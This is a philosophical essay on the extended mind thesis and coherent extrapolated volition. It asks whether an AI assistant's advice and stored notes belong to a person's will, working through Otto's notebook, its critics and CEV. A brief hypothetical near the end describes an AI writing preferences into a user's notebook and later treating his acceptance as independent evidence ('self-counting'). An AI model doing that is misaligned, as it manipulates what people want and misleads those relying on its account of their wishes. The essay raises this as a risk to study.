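# The extended mind thesis and whether thinking handed to an AI belongs to a person's volition

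## Volition, extrapolation and thinking done outside the head

The extended mind thesis is the claim in philosophy of mind that things outside the body, such as a notebook, can be literal parts of a person's mind when they play the role that memory or reasoning plays inside the head. AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what people want, or what is good for them. In some alignment proposals, a powerful AI would act on people's *extrapolated volition*, roughly what they would want if they knew more and thought better. The AI would have to start from a description of each person. Many people now do part of their remembering, judging and deciding with an AI assistant, so whoever specifies the description has to decide whether to include the assistant. Leaving it out may omit plans and reasons that the person keeps nowhere else, but including it could mean counting the leanings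 of a company's product as that person's wishes.

### Decision and volition

The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay from the Singularity Institute, an AI safety group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. Fred guesses A and asks for it, but the diamond is in B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of A his *decision*, but says his *volition* is for B, since he wants the diamond. A helper who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

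Yudkowsky describes what goes wrong there in four ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box, and B would have made him happier. He will predictably wish he had chosen B. He wanted the box with the diamond, and "box A" was only his guess at which box that was. He would have picked B if he had known the one relevant fact. All four descriptions apply in this story, but they don't always apply together. Suppose somebody talks Fred into being content with an empty box just after he opens A. He is now neither disappointed nor regretful, so the first two descriptions no longer apply, but the last two still do. This difference matters when an AI can influence the people it serves.

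A mild form of the distinction already guides commercial assistants. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, tells the model to attend to a user's final goals as well as the immediate request. Someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so the model should mention other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. Extrapolation in Yudkowsky's sense goes much further.

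### The formula for coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI should begin by acting on the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind. He defines this as what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had also "grown up farther together". The AI would act only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges, where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". Humanity's wishes would also govern the procedure itself, with its volition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted".

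The boxes example illustrates *knew more*, since Fred would ask for box B if he knew the truth about the diamond. *Thought faster* covers thinking better as well as thinking longer. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see and prefer a much simpler method after another week of thought.

*Were more the people we wished we were* deals with desires that a person disowns. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which Fred himself believes is never a reason to kill. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, even though Fred actually decided on it.

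The phrase *had grown up farther together* means that the extrapolation includes people's influence on one another. Real people argue with and learn from each other, so Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person Fred would become if he made every decision alone in a padded cell. The process may still exclude some social dynamics as not worth extrapolating, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

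The clause about convergence covers futures that depend on choices humanity has not yet made, where the AI should leave options open. The clause about coherence covers agreement between people, and it considers how strong preferences are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused preference of 60%. Of the two procedural clauses, one lets people's wishes determine which of their desires to include, and the other allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

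Yudkowsky says in the essay that all this states an aim without giving a method for reaching it. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on Arbital, an explanatory wiki on AI alignment, reserves CEV for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are already confident that they can align it on complicated targets. It also summarizes the changes to an individual as more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some added self-control.

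### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how much to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the best anyone can say is that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would turn down a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. *Distance* depends on how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now, and on how firm the steps that led to it were. Box B is a short-distance case because Fred would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. A medium-distance volition needs long education and argument before it looks obvious in hindsight, and Yudkowsky counts sparing Steve as an example. The present Fred would find a long-distance volition incomprehensible.

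Yudkowsky calls these quantities ad hoc and gives no way to compute them, but they shape the proposal. When spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. Distance should weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". In dealings between human beings, Yudkowsky permits only short distances. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands.

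None of the three measures accounts for where a wish came from. A wish that an assistant talked someone into last month would score well on all three if it were steady, free of contradiction and easy to explain to that person.

### The starting point

Before any of this can happen, the AI needs knowledge about Fred. Yudkowsky suggests that this could include a full readout of Fred's brain state or an approximate model of his state of mind. If minds stop at the skull, the two phrases describe much the same thing. If the extended mind thesis is right, they differ for anyone who keeps part of their memory or reasoning elsewhere, and Yudkowsky does not say in the essay what to do with that part. In its question-and-answer section he mentions a detailed model of each individual mind, which does not settle the question either. A later page on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion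 of CEV takes place, refers to extrapolating "our brains". That seems closer to an answer, but the page is about what the word "right" means, and the phrase was probably not meant to settle whether notebooks and assistants count.

An extrapolation's *starting point* is the description from which it begins, which might cover the brain alone or the brain together with the assistant. The choice seems to matter little for a fact such as the location of a diamond, because an AI that gives Fred all the facts will correct his mistakes wherever he stored them. It is much less clear that the choice matters little for things that extra facts do not settle, such as a promise, an order of priorities, or a habit of giving some considerations more weight than others. Yudkowsky insists that an extrapolation must work forward from the current self, not backward from an ideal. If two starting points contain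 different priorities, the same process of extrapolation may therefore produce different results.

### Offloading memory, judgement and deliberation

Psychologists call moving mental work out of the head *cognitive offloading*. Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) defines it as any physical action that changes what a task requires of the mind, so that the task takes less mental effort. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The phone reminder is the relevant example for AI assistants, where cognitive offloading can be read as using something outside the head to do mental work that one would otherwise do oneself.

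Tools differ in the work they take over. Search engines take over memory and calculators take over computation, while generative AI can also take over reasoning and evaluation, as Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, point out. Where volition is concerned it helps to separate three kinds of work:

- *Memory.* Someone sets a phone reminder for the dentist. They made the appointment themselves, and the phone only gives it back.
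- *Judgement.* Someone new in town asks an assistant which supermarket to use. The question is theirs and the verdict is the assistant's.
- *Deliberation.* Someone asks an assistant to think through whether they should leave their job. Now the assistant also supplies the considerations and the weight each one gets.

Going down the list, less and less of the content starts with the person.

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) gives the supermarket example. A newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to shop and goes to Waitrose, an upmarket chain, because the chatbot suggested it. The newcomer keeps going there and comes to identify with a "posh" crowd, although their own beliefs might have led them to the cheaper ALDI. Guingrich and colleagues call this *belief offloading*. In its full form, a belief depends on the AI's output, the person acts on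 it, and the belief keeps guiding them afterwards. Guingrich and colleagues would class the exchange as mere cognitive offloading if the newcomer had asked for a nearby shop with good prices and good products. The example is invented and the distinction is narrow, but it is real, because the newcomer chose the standards in the second request.

Offloading can weaken people's memory of a task, though how much depends on how they go about it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) recounts three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 participants in each. Offloading improved performance on the task at hand but worsened it on a surprise memory test. When participants knew about the test beforehand, the loss almost disappeared, even though the experimenters forced them to offload. Remembering the details of a task is, however, very different from knowing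 what one wants.

Zhu and colleagues come closer to that with a three-wave survey of 589 students and early-career workers. They measured how far people let AI do their core thinking and how far they used it to prompt their own. The two habits were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08), and both were associated with similar immediate benefits. Only letting AI do the core thinking was associated with a sense of having ceded control over one's thinking, and that sense was associated with lower self-rated independent judgement. Self-ratings and correlations cannot show that AI use caused any of this, but they suggest that users would find it hard to tell from immediate experience which habit they had fallen into.

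### Three ways to treat an assistant's contribution

Suppose a woman asks her assistant whether to accept a better-paid job in another city. The assistant answers that living near her family matters more to her than money, and that she should decline. An AI that later extrapolates her volition could handle this answer in three ways.

| Treatment | What the extrapolating AI does | The job advice |
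|---|---|---|
| Part of the person | Extrapolates the contribution with the rest of her | Counts "family matters more" among her own thoughts, and works out what becomes of it when she knows more |
| Information | Replaces it with better information | Drops the advice and uses the best available facts about the job, her family and her |
| Outside influence | Discounts or removes it | Works out what she would want if the assistant had never given the advice |

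The extended mind thesis supports the first treatment. Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders*, observe that on this thesis the work of such tools becomes as essential to a person's cognition as the brain. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position: AI as Part of Self*, go further and argue that researchers should model AI as a component of the self and look for safety in how human and AI regulate each other. They also warn against "cognitive surrender", or handing authority to a machine without reflection, so even on their view much of what an assistant produces might not count as the person's own thought. The obvious danger is that a bias from the assistant's training passes into what the AI regards as her will.

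Treating the contribution as information works for plain matters of fact. In an example from Arbital, a friend asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and a helper who knows this brings lemonade. If the friend had relied on a shopping app that listed orange juice, nobody would consult the app again after looking in the refrigerator. The job advice is harder because there is no comparable way to check it. Whether family matters more to her than money may be partly up to her, and she may have made it true by accepting it.

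The third treatment also has a basis in the CEV literature. The LessWrong page distinguishes valid arguments from things that merely change a mind, such as, at the extreme, rotating pixel patterns that "hack" a brain. Arbital notes that an AI cannot find out what is right by predicting what civilisation will think in a thousand years, partly because the AI itself would affect the outcome. But removing every outside influence would bring back the padded cell. People get much of what they believe and value from parents, friends and books, and Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include that kind of growth. So the third treatment needs some test for which influences to remove, and that test cannot depend only on whether an influence came from outside.

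None of these authors proposes the three-way sorting itself. It is a device for comparing the cases in the sections that follow, and each case goes through it. A single case may well divide, with a stored date treated in one way and a piece of advice in another. The comparison serves to answer three questions:

1. Are an assistant's outputs part of what an AI should extrapolate when it works out what a person wants?
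2. Does heavy offloading weaken a person's own volition? This suspected weakening, or *dilution*, could mean that people lose the ability to work out what they want, that their behaviour becomes thinner evidence of what they want, or that the wants themselves change.
3. How could an aligned AI avoid *self-counting*, that is, treating wishes or beliefs that it produced in people as independent evidence of what those people want?

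## Otto's notebook: memory kept outside the head

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers made the best-known argument for the extended mind thesis in *The extended mind* (1998). Their main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes in a notebook what other people would remember and looks it up when he needs it. Because a notebook adds nothing to what people write in it, one can use Otto's case to ask what belongs to a person's mind and volition without also asking what a machine has contributed.

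### From rotated shapes to the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers discuss mental processing before beliefs. They imagine a person at a screen who has to judge whether various shapes will fit into sockets. In the first case, she rotates the shapes in her head. In the second, she can also press a button that rotates the image on the screen. In the third, set in the future, she has a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer did, and she chooses between the implant and her ordinary imagination.

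Players of the computer game Tetris are in the second situation. In a study by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio that Clark and Chalmers cite, turning a piece 90 degrees with the button takes about 300 milliseconds, including about 200 to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Besides turning pieces to position them, players often turn them to find out whether they will fit. Kirsh and Maglio call this an *epistemic action*, meaning one that changes the world to make some thinking easier.

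Clark and Chalmers argue that rotation by the implant is thinking just as much as ordinary mental rotation is. Rotation by the button has the same computational structure, except that the person and the machine share the work. So if the implant's rotation is part of her thinking, the button's should be too, unless being inside the skull makes the difference, which is the point in dispute. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later set of replies to critics, Clark adds the example of a Martian who naturally has fast-rotation machinery in its head. Nobody would hesitate to call the Martian's rotations mental.

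The general rule behind these cases is the *parity principle*. According to this principle, a part of the world is part of a cognitive process when it does a job that people would readily accept as cognitive if it were done in the head. The outside process doesn't have to resemble anything human brains do, since the Martian's machinery would also count.

One objection is that the Tetris button stays with the console, while a mind goes wherever its owner goes. Clark and Chalmers see some merit in this, but they think the underlying issue is reliability. An engineer who always carries a slide rule on his belt can rely on it about as much as on his own arithmetic. Brains also fail sometimes, in sleep or after too much to drink, and nobody concludes that what they do the rest of the time isn't thinking.

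### Otto, Inga and Twin Otto

The example of Otto is meant to answer someone who accepts all of this about processing but still holds that beliefs and desires are in the brain. His counterpart is Inga, whose memory works normally. She hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed this even before she recalled it. Philosophers call such a belief *standing*, and a belief that someone is thinking at the moment *occurrent*. Otto hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and walks there. Clark and Chalmers claim that the notebook entry does for Otto what the stored memory does for Inga, and that he too had the belief before he looked.

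The usual response is that, before he looked, Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and that he came to believe the museum was on 53rd Street when he read it. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step". He answers that one could describe Inga the same way, as first believing that her memory held the address and then learning what it was. Nobody does, because she uses her memory without thinking about it, and Otto uses his notebook the same way. The extra step would appear in explanations of nearly everything Otto does, and Clark and Chalmers think it would add nothing to them.

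Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, a physical duplicate of Otto from the skin inwards who once mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum was on 51st Street, so he walks there. If the notebooks hold beliefs, the two men believe different things even though nothing in their heads differs.

Clark and Chalmers consider other differences between Otto and Inga and find them shallow. Somebody could take Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto's access is slower, but Inga's friend Lucy would still have beliefs if she had a poor connection to her biological memory. Otto has to look at his notebook, but the Terminator in the film sees its memories displayed in its visual field, and they still count as memories.

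Clark and Chalmers are partly recommending how to use the word "belief". They set aside its ordinary meaning and think people ought to use it in a way that covers Otto's case, because the wider concept is more unified and explains more. Much of the later dispute is therefore about which concept is most useful, and the answer may depend on the purpose. A concept that helps a psychologist predict behaviour may not be the one an AI needs to work out what somebody wants.

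### The four features

Not everything that a person could look up is something they believe. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case that make it a clear one:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life. Where its contents are relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. When he retrieves something, he automatically endorses it.
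4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

As cases lose these features, the word "belief" fits them less and less well, and in between there may be no definite answer.

Clark and Chalmers doubt the fourth feature because people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever having consciously endorsed them. It would be odd to demand more of a notebook than of a brain. In a footnote they add that the feature makes a person's history part of what belief is, and they would prefer belief to depend mostly on the present. When Clark restates the conditions in his replies, only three remain: the resource is reliably available and typically used, its owner more or less automatically endorses what it provides, and access is easy. He judges that Otto's notebook meets these conditions and a book in a home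 library does not. Mobile access to Google also fails, because its users don't automatically endorse what they find.

Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto believes newly added information if someone has tampered with his notebook, and they deliberately leave the question open. If we drop the fourth feature and keep the other three, he would seem to believe it, provided the forgery is good enough for him to trust.

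### Extended desire and the extended self

The argument so far concerns belief, but volition is about what people want. Clark and Chalmers say very little about desire. In their story, Otto's wish to see the exhibition is in his head, and only the address is in the notebook. They mention desires alongside beliefs when they say that Otto's action has the same kind of explanation as Inga's, so a desire could presumably be outside the head for the same reason a belief could. Their one example is a waiter at a favourite restaurant, who might store a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals. They add in a parenthesis that one might even see this as a case of extended desire.

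Clark and Chalmers don't develop the remark, but it might apply to a customer who has stopped reading the menu and always wants what the waiter brings, because she has left part of her preference with him. Clark and Chalmers require a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility before one person's mind can include part of another's, and a waiter could meet that standard for dinner. But he could also have his own reasons for choosing a dish, such as too much trout in the kitchen, and those reasons may then shape what she wants.

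Clark and Chalmers extend their argument from beliefs to the self. Most people accept that their beliefs are part of who they are, including the many they aren't currently thinking about. If some of Otto's beliefs are in his notebook, then Otto is best seen as a system made up of a biological organism and a notebook. Clark and Chalmers expect this to have moral consequences, for instance that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter in the same way as interfering with the person.

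This step from mind to self makes the notebook relevant to Yudkowsky's proposal. If Otto is the larger system, an AI that extrapolates from his brain alone leaves out part of the person it is meant to serve. But Harris, who defends one version of the extended mind thesis, denies that an extended mind implies an extended self. In his view, the subject of the extended mental states is a different individual from the one who uses the notebook. An AI would then need a reason to choose between extrapolating the man's volition and the larger system's.

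### A part or only a tool

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark and others of a *coupling-constitution fallacy*, the mistake of concluding that something is part of a mind because it interacts closely with that mind. They illustrate it with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Similarly, the nerve cells that lead to a muscle make it contract, but they aren't part of the muscle. In their view, always carrying a notebook and trusting it implicitly is just more interaction of the same kind.

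According to Adams and Aizawa, whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind depends on the nature of what goes on in it. They propose a "mark of the cognitive", though they admit that psychology has no settled theory of one. On their account, cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process that involve *non-derived content*, which is content that doesn't depend on a convention. The words "53rd Street" on paper mean what they do because English speakers use them that way. A thought about 53rd Street, they hold, has its meaning without any such agreement. They accept that minds could in principle extend beyond the body, but claim that, on the present evidence, human minds do not.

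In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark answers with a joke of the same form about a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex. It would be silly to say that the neuron thinks there is a spiral in front of the monkey, but the neuron is still part of what does the monkey's thinking. Clark claims only that coupling makes the notebook part of a thinking system, not that the notebook itself thinks. On content, he imagines Martians who store exact images of printed pages in their heads and read them later. The images have only conventional meaning, but most people would still count them as part of the Martians' memory. The whole process of Otto reading an entry also includes plenty of non-derived content.

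This seems to answer the charge of fallacy, at least in its simple form. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also reject the charge, but they think it hides a good question about when cognition spreads over a coupled system. They answer that the whole system must take responsibility for what it does with meanings. A notebook can't take responsibility for anything, so Otto's case presumably depends largely on whether he corrects entries that turn out to be wrong.

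Clark adds that even if somebody found a mark of the cognitive, it would show only which things are fit to be parts of *some* mind. To decide *whose* mind a part belongs to, one would still have to look at how it is connected. This matters for extrapolation because an AI can't use a theory of content alone to determine whether an entry expresses Otto's wishes or his neighbour's.

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert (2004) accepts that people depend on tools far more than psychologists used to suppose. He calls this view *embedded cognition* and contrasts it with *extended cognition*, on which the tools are literally parts of the thinking. The philosopher Wheeler illustrates the difference with a jigsaw puzzle. On both views, someone solves it partly by picking up the pieces and trying them out, but only on the extended view are the pieces, along with the active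 parts of the brain, physical parts of the thinking. Rupert argues that embedded cognition can explain everything that needs explaining. Something can help explain an event without being part of it. For example, understanding the German invasion of Poland requires knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy is not part of the invasion. Because embedded cognition disturbs ordinary ideas about the mind much less, he thinks we should prefer it unless the extended view explains more.

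He then argues that the four features create a dilemma. Otto can always call directory assistance, gets through easily and accepts whatever number the operator gives him, so by the first three features alone he already believes every listed phone number in the country, which is absurd. Adding the fourth feature avoids this result, because Otto never consciously endorsed those numbers. But conscious endorsement happens inside Otto. If it determines what counts as his belief, the organism has a privileged position after all, and it is more natural to call the notebook a tool he uses.

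Clark's verdict on Google suggests one way out, since people usually check what a search engine gives them, but it doesn't work well for telephone numbers, which hardly anyone checks. Rupert mentions another, which is to accept that the organism has a privileged position and say that its endorsement can still make outside things part of the mind. He thinks this leaves little reason to prefer extension to embedding. It may still be the most attractive option for volition, since it is not strange for a resolve to become someone's own through something that person did.

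Rupert's other argument draws on memory experiments. In one, people learn a list of married couples, such as John and Sally. They are then told that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and have to learn the new pairs, such as John and Mary. They learn the second list more slowly because the old pairs interfere. In another experiment, by Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower, people had to remember pairs of words such as "cow" and "ball". Those who made up their own sentence to connect the words did better than those who only read one. Rupert sees no reason to expect either effect in somebody who writes the pairs down and looks them up. He concludes that notebooks and biological memory are different kinds of thing, and that a category wide enough to cover both would explain very little.

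Clark had answered similar objections from others by arguing that only the broad role of stored information matters. The information has to be trusted, and it has to guide choice and reasoning in roughly the usual ways. An alien whose recall was slightly faster than a human's, or less prone to loss, would still have beliefs. Some other defenders welcome the differences. Wheeler quotes John Sutton's view that outside parts of a mind "need not mimic or replicate" the inner ones, because each can contribute something the other lacks.

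Rupert is surely right that someone who studies learning curves should keep the two kinds of memory apart. It is less clear that an AI trying to find out what Otto wants should do the same, because how fast he learned something has little to do with whether he stands by it. A related objection, in Popple's *The Write Kind of Memory* (2026), matters more for that AI. Popple accepts that a thing's role decides whether it is part of a mind, but argues that the notebook doesn't have the role of memory, since biological memory reconstructs and regulates what it holds. Clark concedes that notebook entries, unlike memories, don't shift and merge while they are stored. This is an advantage when the entry is an address. But a resolve held in a healthy memory may fade as the reasons for it lose their force, while one written in the notebook stays as firm as when Otto wrote it.

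### A robot, a twin and a demon

Gertler objects to the thesis in *The Narrow Mind*, though she agrees that Otto's entries have the same status as the standing beliefs in his brain. She concludes that neither belongs to the mind in the sense that defines the self. In her view, only occurrent states strictly do, meaning what a person is thinking, feeling or wanting at the moment. Standing beliefs count as mental only in a secondary way, because they can become occurrent or affect the states that do.

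Part of Gertler's case is about action. Otto's entry sends him to 53rd Street only because he reads it and forms an occurrent belief. If Twin Otto had written 51st but misread it as 53rd, he would walk the same way as Otto. A defender might reply that standing states can also cause behaviour directly. In response, Gertler imagines that Otto programs a robot with the contents of his notebook. If those contents are among his beliefs and can cause action without passing through his conscious thought, the robot's movements seem to be Otto's actions. Limiting his behaviour to movements of his own body would go against the spirit of Clark and Chalmers's view. It also wouldn't solve the problem, because the robot might hit Otto's knee and make his leg shoot out, and the kick would then count as something he did.

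She also argues from introspection. She imagines that Otto shares his notebook with his twin brother Ingo, who has Alzheimer's disease too. Each trusts the other's entries as much as his own, and they can no longer tell who wrote what. If the notebook is part of both minds, the brothers share the very same beliefs, and Otto learns about his own beliefs the same way Ingo does. But people normally assume they have access to their own minds that nobody else has.

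Clark's replies don't mention Gertler, but some of them apply to her argument. An earlier critic, Keith Butler, held that the brain is the real mind because it has final control over action. Clark answers that the same test could be applied inside the head, where it would shrink the mind to the frontal lobes if they alone had final control. He also thinks that the privacy of a person's memories is just a fact about present-day brains, and that they would still be that person's memories if scientists let someone else look into them occasionally. Clark and Chalmers had already objected that a self made only of occurrent states would lose its continuity over time. Gertler compares such a self to the cars from one factory, which belong together because of their shared origin, although the factory is not a car.

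Gertler's narrow mind would make a poor starting point for extrapolation, whatever its merits as an account of the self. A person in dreamless sleep would have almost nothing to extrapolate, and a person with a toothache would have mainly the pain. Any proposal like CEV has to include long-held values, which are mostly standing states. But by Gertler's own argument, what is stored in the notebook has as good a claim to be included as what is stored in the brain. Anyone who wants to include the values in Otto's brain and leave out the ones in his notebook will need a reason from outside that argument.

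Gertler's last example comes closest to the problem of influence. A demon controls Elsa by putting occurrent beliefs into her head as he pleases. He is always there, his messages need no decoding and she can't help accepting them, so the first three features are present. Gertler adds the fourth by supposing that Elsa once thought the demon was virtuous and gave him permission to decide what she should believe. By Clark and Chalmers's standard, the demon would then be part of Elsa's mind. But if Elsa wonders whether a demon controls her, she is wondering about something outside herself.

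Read strictly, the fourth feature can probably exclude the demon from Elsa's mind, because it requires conscious endorsement of the particular information. Otto endorsed the information in his notebook, whereas Elsa endorsed only an arrangement and none of the beliefs it produced. Clark's three conditions provide no such reason to exclude the demon. Elsa's case therefore gives some support to the feature that Clark and Chalmers trusted least.

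### Tampering and trust

Kim Sterelny, a philosopher who approaches these questions through evolution, doubts the usefulness of the extended mind thesis more than its truth. In *Minds: Extended or scaffolded?* (2010), he says that the thesis is "not false", but he treats cases like Otto's as an extreme form of something much more general, which he calls *scaffolding*. People make tools and arrange information around them to act more intelligently, and a few of these supports are as personal and reliable as Otto's notebook. In *Scaffolding Knowledge* (2022), Tanesini also prefers to explain what Otto knows by scaffolding rather than extension.

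Sterelny makes a sharper objection in an earlier chapter, *Externalism, epistemic artefacts and the extended mind* (2004), which Clark discusses at length. Sterelny argues that other agents can sabotage notebooks, maps and compasses because these are in a shared space. The parts of a body have evolved to work together, and signals between them don't normally need checking, but animals have had to become wary of signals from outside. He concludes that there is a firm boundary between the organism and its tools.

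Clark agrees that the danger is real but denies that people are always on their guard. In experiments on change blindness, viewers fail to notice large alterations to a film scene while they are attending to something else. Stage magicians exploit the same weakness. Clark explains that people rely on the visible scene as a stable store instead of memorising it, because in ordinary life nobody secretly rearranges it. He proposes judging whether a channel works more like perception or internal memory partly by how much its user guards against deception, with less checking counting towards memory. If Otto found out that somebody was altering his notebook and became cautious, the notebook would then stop being part of his mind.

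This is a plausible account of how Otto's thinking works, but it has an awkward result for volition. If a clumsy forgery makes Otto wary of the notebook, it stops being part of his mind, but if he never suspects the forgery, the notebook remains part of his mind, false entries included. Clark does add that what matters is a normal level of vulnerability, and that people's habits of checking are a good guide to it. That holds while tampering is rare, but those habits would be a poor guide if someone had a lasting interest in what Otto wants and could imitate his handwriting.

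### Two entries and what becomes of them

Suppose an AI has to work out Otto's volition, and Otto has made Twin Otto's mistake and written in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street. If the AI starts from Otto's brain and notebook together, it finds a false belief about the address, and the step that Yudkowsky calls *knew more* replaces it with the true one. If it starts from the brain alone, it finds a man who wants to see an exhibition and has no belief about the address, and the same step supplies one. Either way, his volition is to go to 53rd Street. This is a short-distance case, like Fred and the diamond, and the AI can treat the entry as information without deciding where Otto's mind stops.

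The second entry records a resolution Otto made some years ago to leave his paintings to the local school and never sell them, whatever anyone offered. This morning a dealer offered him a very good price. Otto hasn't looked in the notebook, and he is inclined to accept. He knows what the paintings are worth and how much the school would like them, so learning more facts about them wouldn't settle the matter for him.

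If the starting point includes the notebook, the resolve is already one of Otto's wants, and it conflicts with his inclination to sell and take the money. The resolve may record how Otto wished to act when tempted, so Yudkowsky's phrase "more the people we wished we were" can apply to it. It stands unless something in the extrapolation defeats it. If the starting point is the brain alone, it includes the inclination but not the resolve. The AI will still tell Otto about the entry, since it is a fact that he wrote it, but he will learn of it as a fact about his earlier self and have to decide whether to adopt the resolve again.

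The two starting points may lead to the same result. Otto's habit of endorsing what he finds in the notebook is in his brain, and it might lead him to accept the resolve as soon as he reads it. But an extrapolation is supposed to make people think better, and an Otto who thought better might stop endorsing entries automatically. (Whether the extrapolation should also restore the memory he has lost to illness is a separate question.) If he considers the matter afresh, he could decide either way, especially if he never wrote down his reasons and nobody else knows them. The starting point therefore determines only whether the resolve holds until something defeats it or has lapsed until Otto renews it.

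A variation on Twin Otto suggests that this matters. Two men have identical bodies and brains. Each once thought hard about what to do with his paintings, wrote his decision in a notebook, and has lived by that entry ever since. One wrote that he would leave them to the school, and the other that he would sell them and travel. An AI that looked only at their brains, and didn't use the notebooks even as a source of information, would attribute the same volition to both men. That seems wrong, which is probably the best reason to count such entries as part of the person.

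Not every entry in Otto's notebook should count as his own. Suppose a dealer gets hold of the notebook and writes, in a good imitation of Otto's hand, that Otto has decided to sell. Otto finds the entry and accepts it without question. The entry has all three of the features that Clark kept: it is reliably available, easy to access and automatically accepted. If the entry were an address, it would make no difference who wrote it, because the AI will check an address against the street. But authorship matters more than almost anything else for a decision, because the AI has nothing comparable to check it against. The AI ought to treat the dealer's entry as an outside influence and remove it, because it lacks the fourth feature, past conscious endorsement.

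Clark and Chalmers's doubt about requiring past conscious endorsement also applies to values, since people take many of theirs from their parents without ever consciously endorsing them. A weaker test might be enough, in which the AI asks whether Otto would keep the entry if he learned how it got there. He would cross out the dealer's forgery, but many people keep the values their parents taught them even after they recognize where those values came from. The test might still miss an influence that had also changed how Otto judges such things.

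Constant use, the first feature, also matters here. Yudkowsky wants extrapolation to start from the current self, but a written resolve can stay in the notebook after Otto has stopped holding it. Past endorsement shows that the resolve was his, and continued use is some evidence that it still is. It is reasonable to count the resolve as something he wants now if he still turns to the entry whenever someone asks about the paintings. An entry he hasn't opened in ten years is better evidence of what he used to want.

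None of this suggests that the notebook has diluted Otto's volition. His illness took his memory, and without the notebook he would have lost the resolve, and everyone would have lost the best evidence of it. A notebook also has no leanings to pass on, unlike an AI assistant, even one with all four features. The AI that serves Otto risks self-counting only if it can write in the notebook too. It might note, to be helpful, that he seems to prefer selling. Months later it could find the note, see that Otto now accepts it, and treat the note and his acceptance as separate signs of what he wants. If Otto and the AI both wrote in the notebook, no one could tell from the page which of them a preference came from, so the AI would have to keep a record of its own entries.

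## An AI assistant in place of the notebook

In a variation on the case, Otto's family replaces his notebook with an AI assistant on his phone. He tells it what he wants to remember, and it stores his words along with its own summaries of their conversations. Unlike the notebook, which only stored information, the assistant also searches the web for him, gives him advice and makes plans, such as how to get to the museum or what to do with his paintings.

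In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would fail their test for being part of a person on several counts, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. But they allowed that information in certain files on a person's own computer might pass, even though the same machine could give access to both. Otto reaches his own notes and other people's web pages through the same assistant, so it makes sense to test its functions separately against the four features of the notebook.

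### Constant use and easy access

The notebook was a constant in Otto's life. Clark and Chalmers illustrate this with a Filofax, a ring-bound personal organiser, which resembles Otto's notebook if its owner rarely acts without consulting it. Its contents count less clearly among her beliefs if she often acts without looking, or answers "I don't know" when she could have looked up the answer.

Otto's assistant meets the constancy condition, because he uses it for everything. Other people may be coming to rely on AI as he does. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 31% of American adults reported interacting with AI several times a day. Most of them can presumably still remember their address and their promises without it. For an ordinary user, the assistant is likely to be a constant only in certain areas, such as appointments.

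A language model, the kind of program behind these assistants, doesn't by itself give Otto easy access to his private information, because its internal parameters hold what it learned in training and his affairs aren't there. Designers can give it a separate store and have software look up relevant passages before it answers, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built such a system, Digital Andy, from Clark's own writings. They cut 58 of his publications into passages, and a second program turned each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings got similar lists. An app converts each typed question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists, and gives them to the language model with the question. The model needs no further training and works from the passages much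 as Otto works from his notebook.

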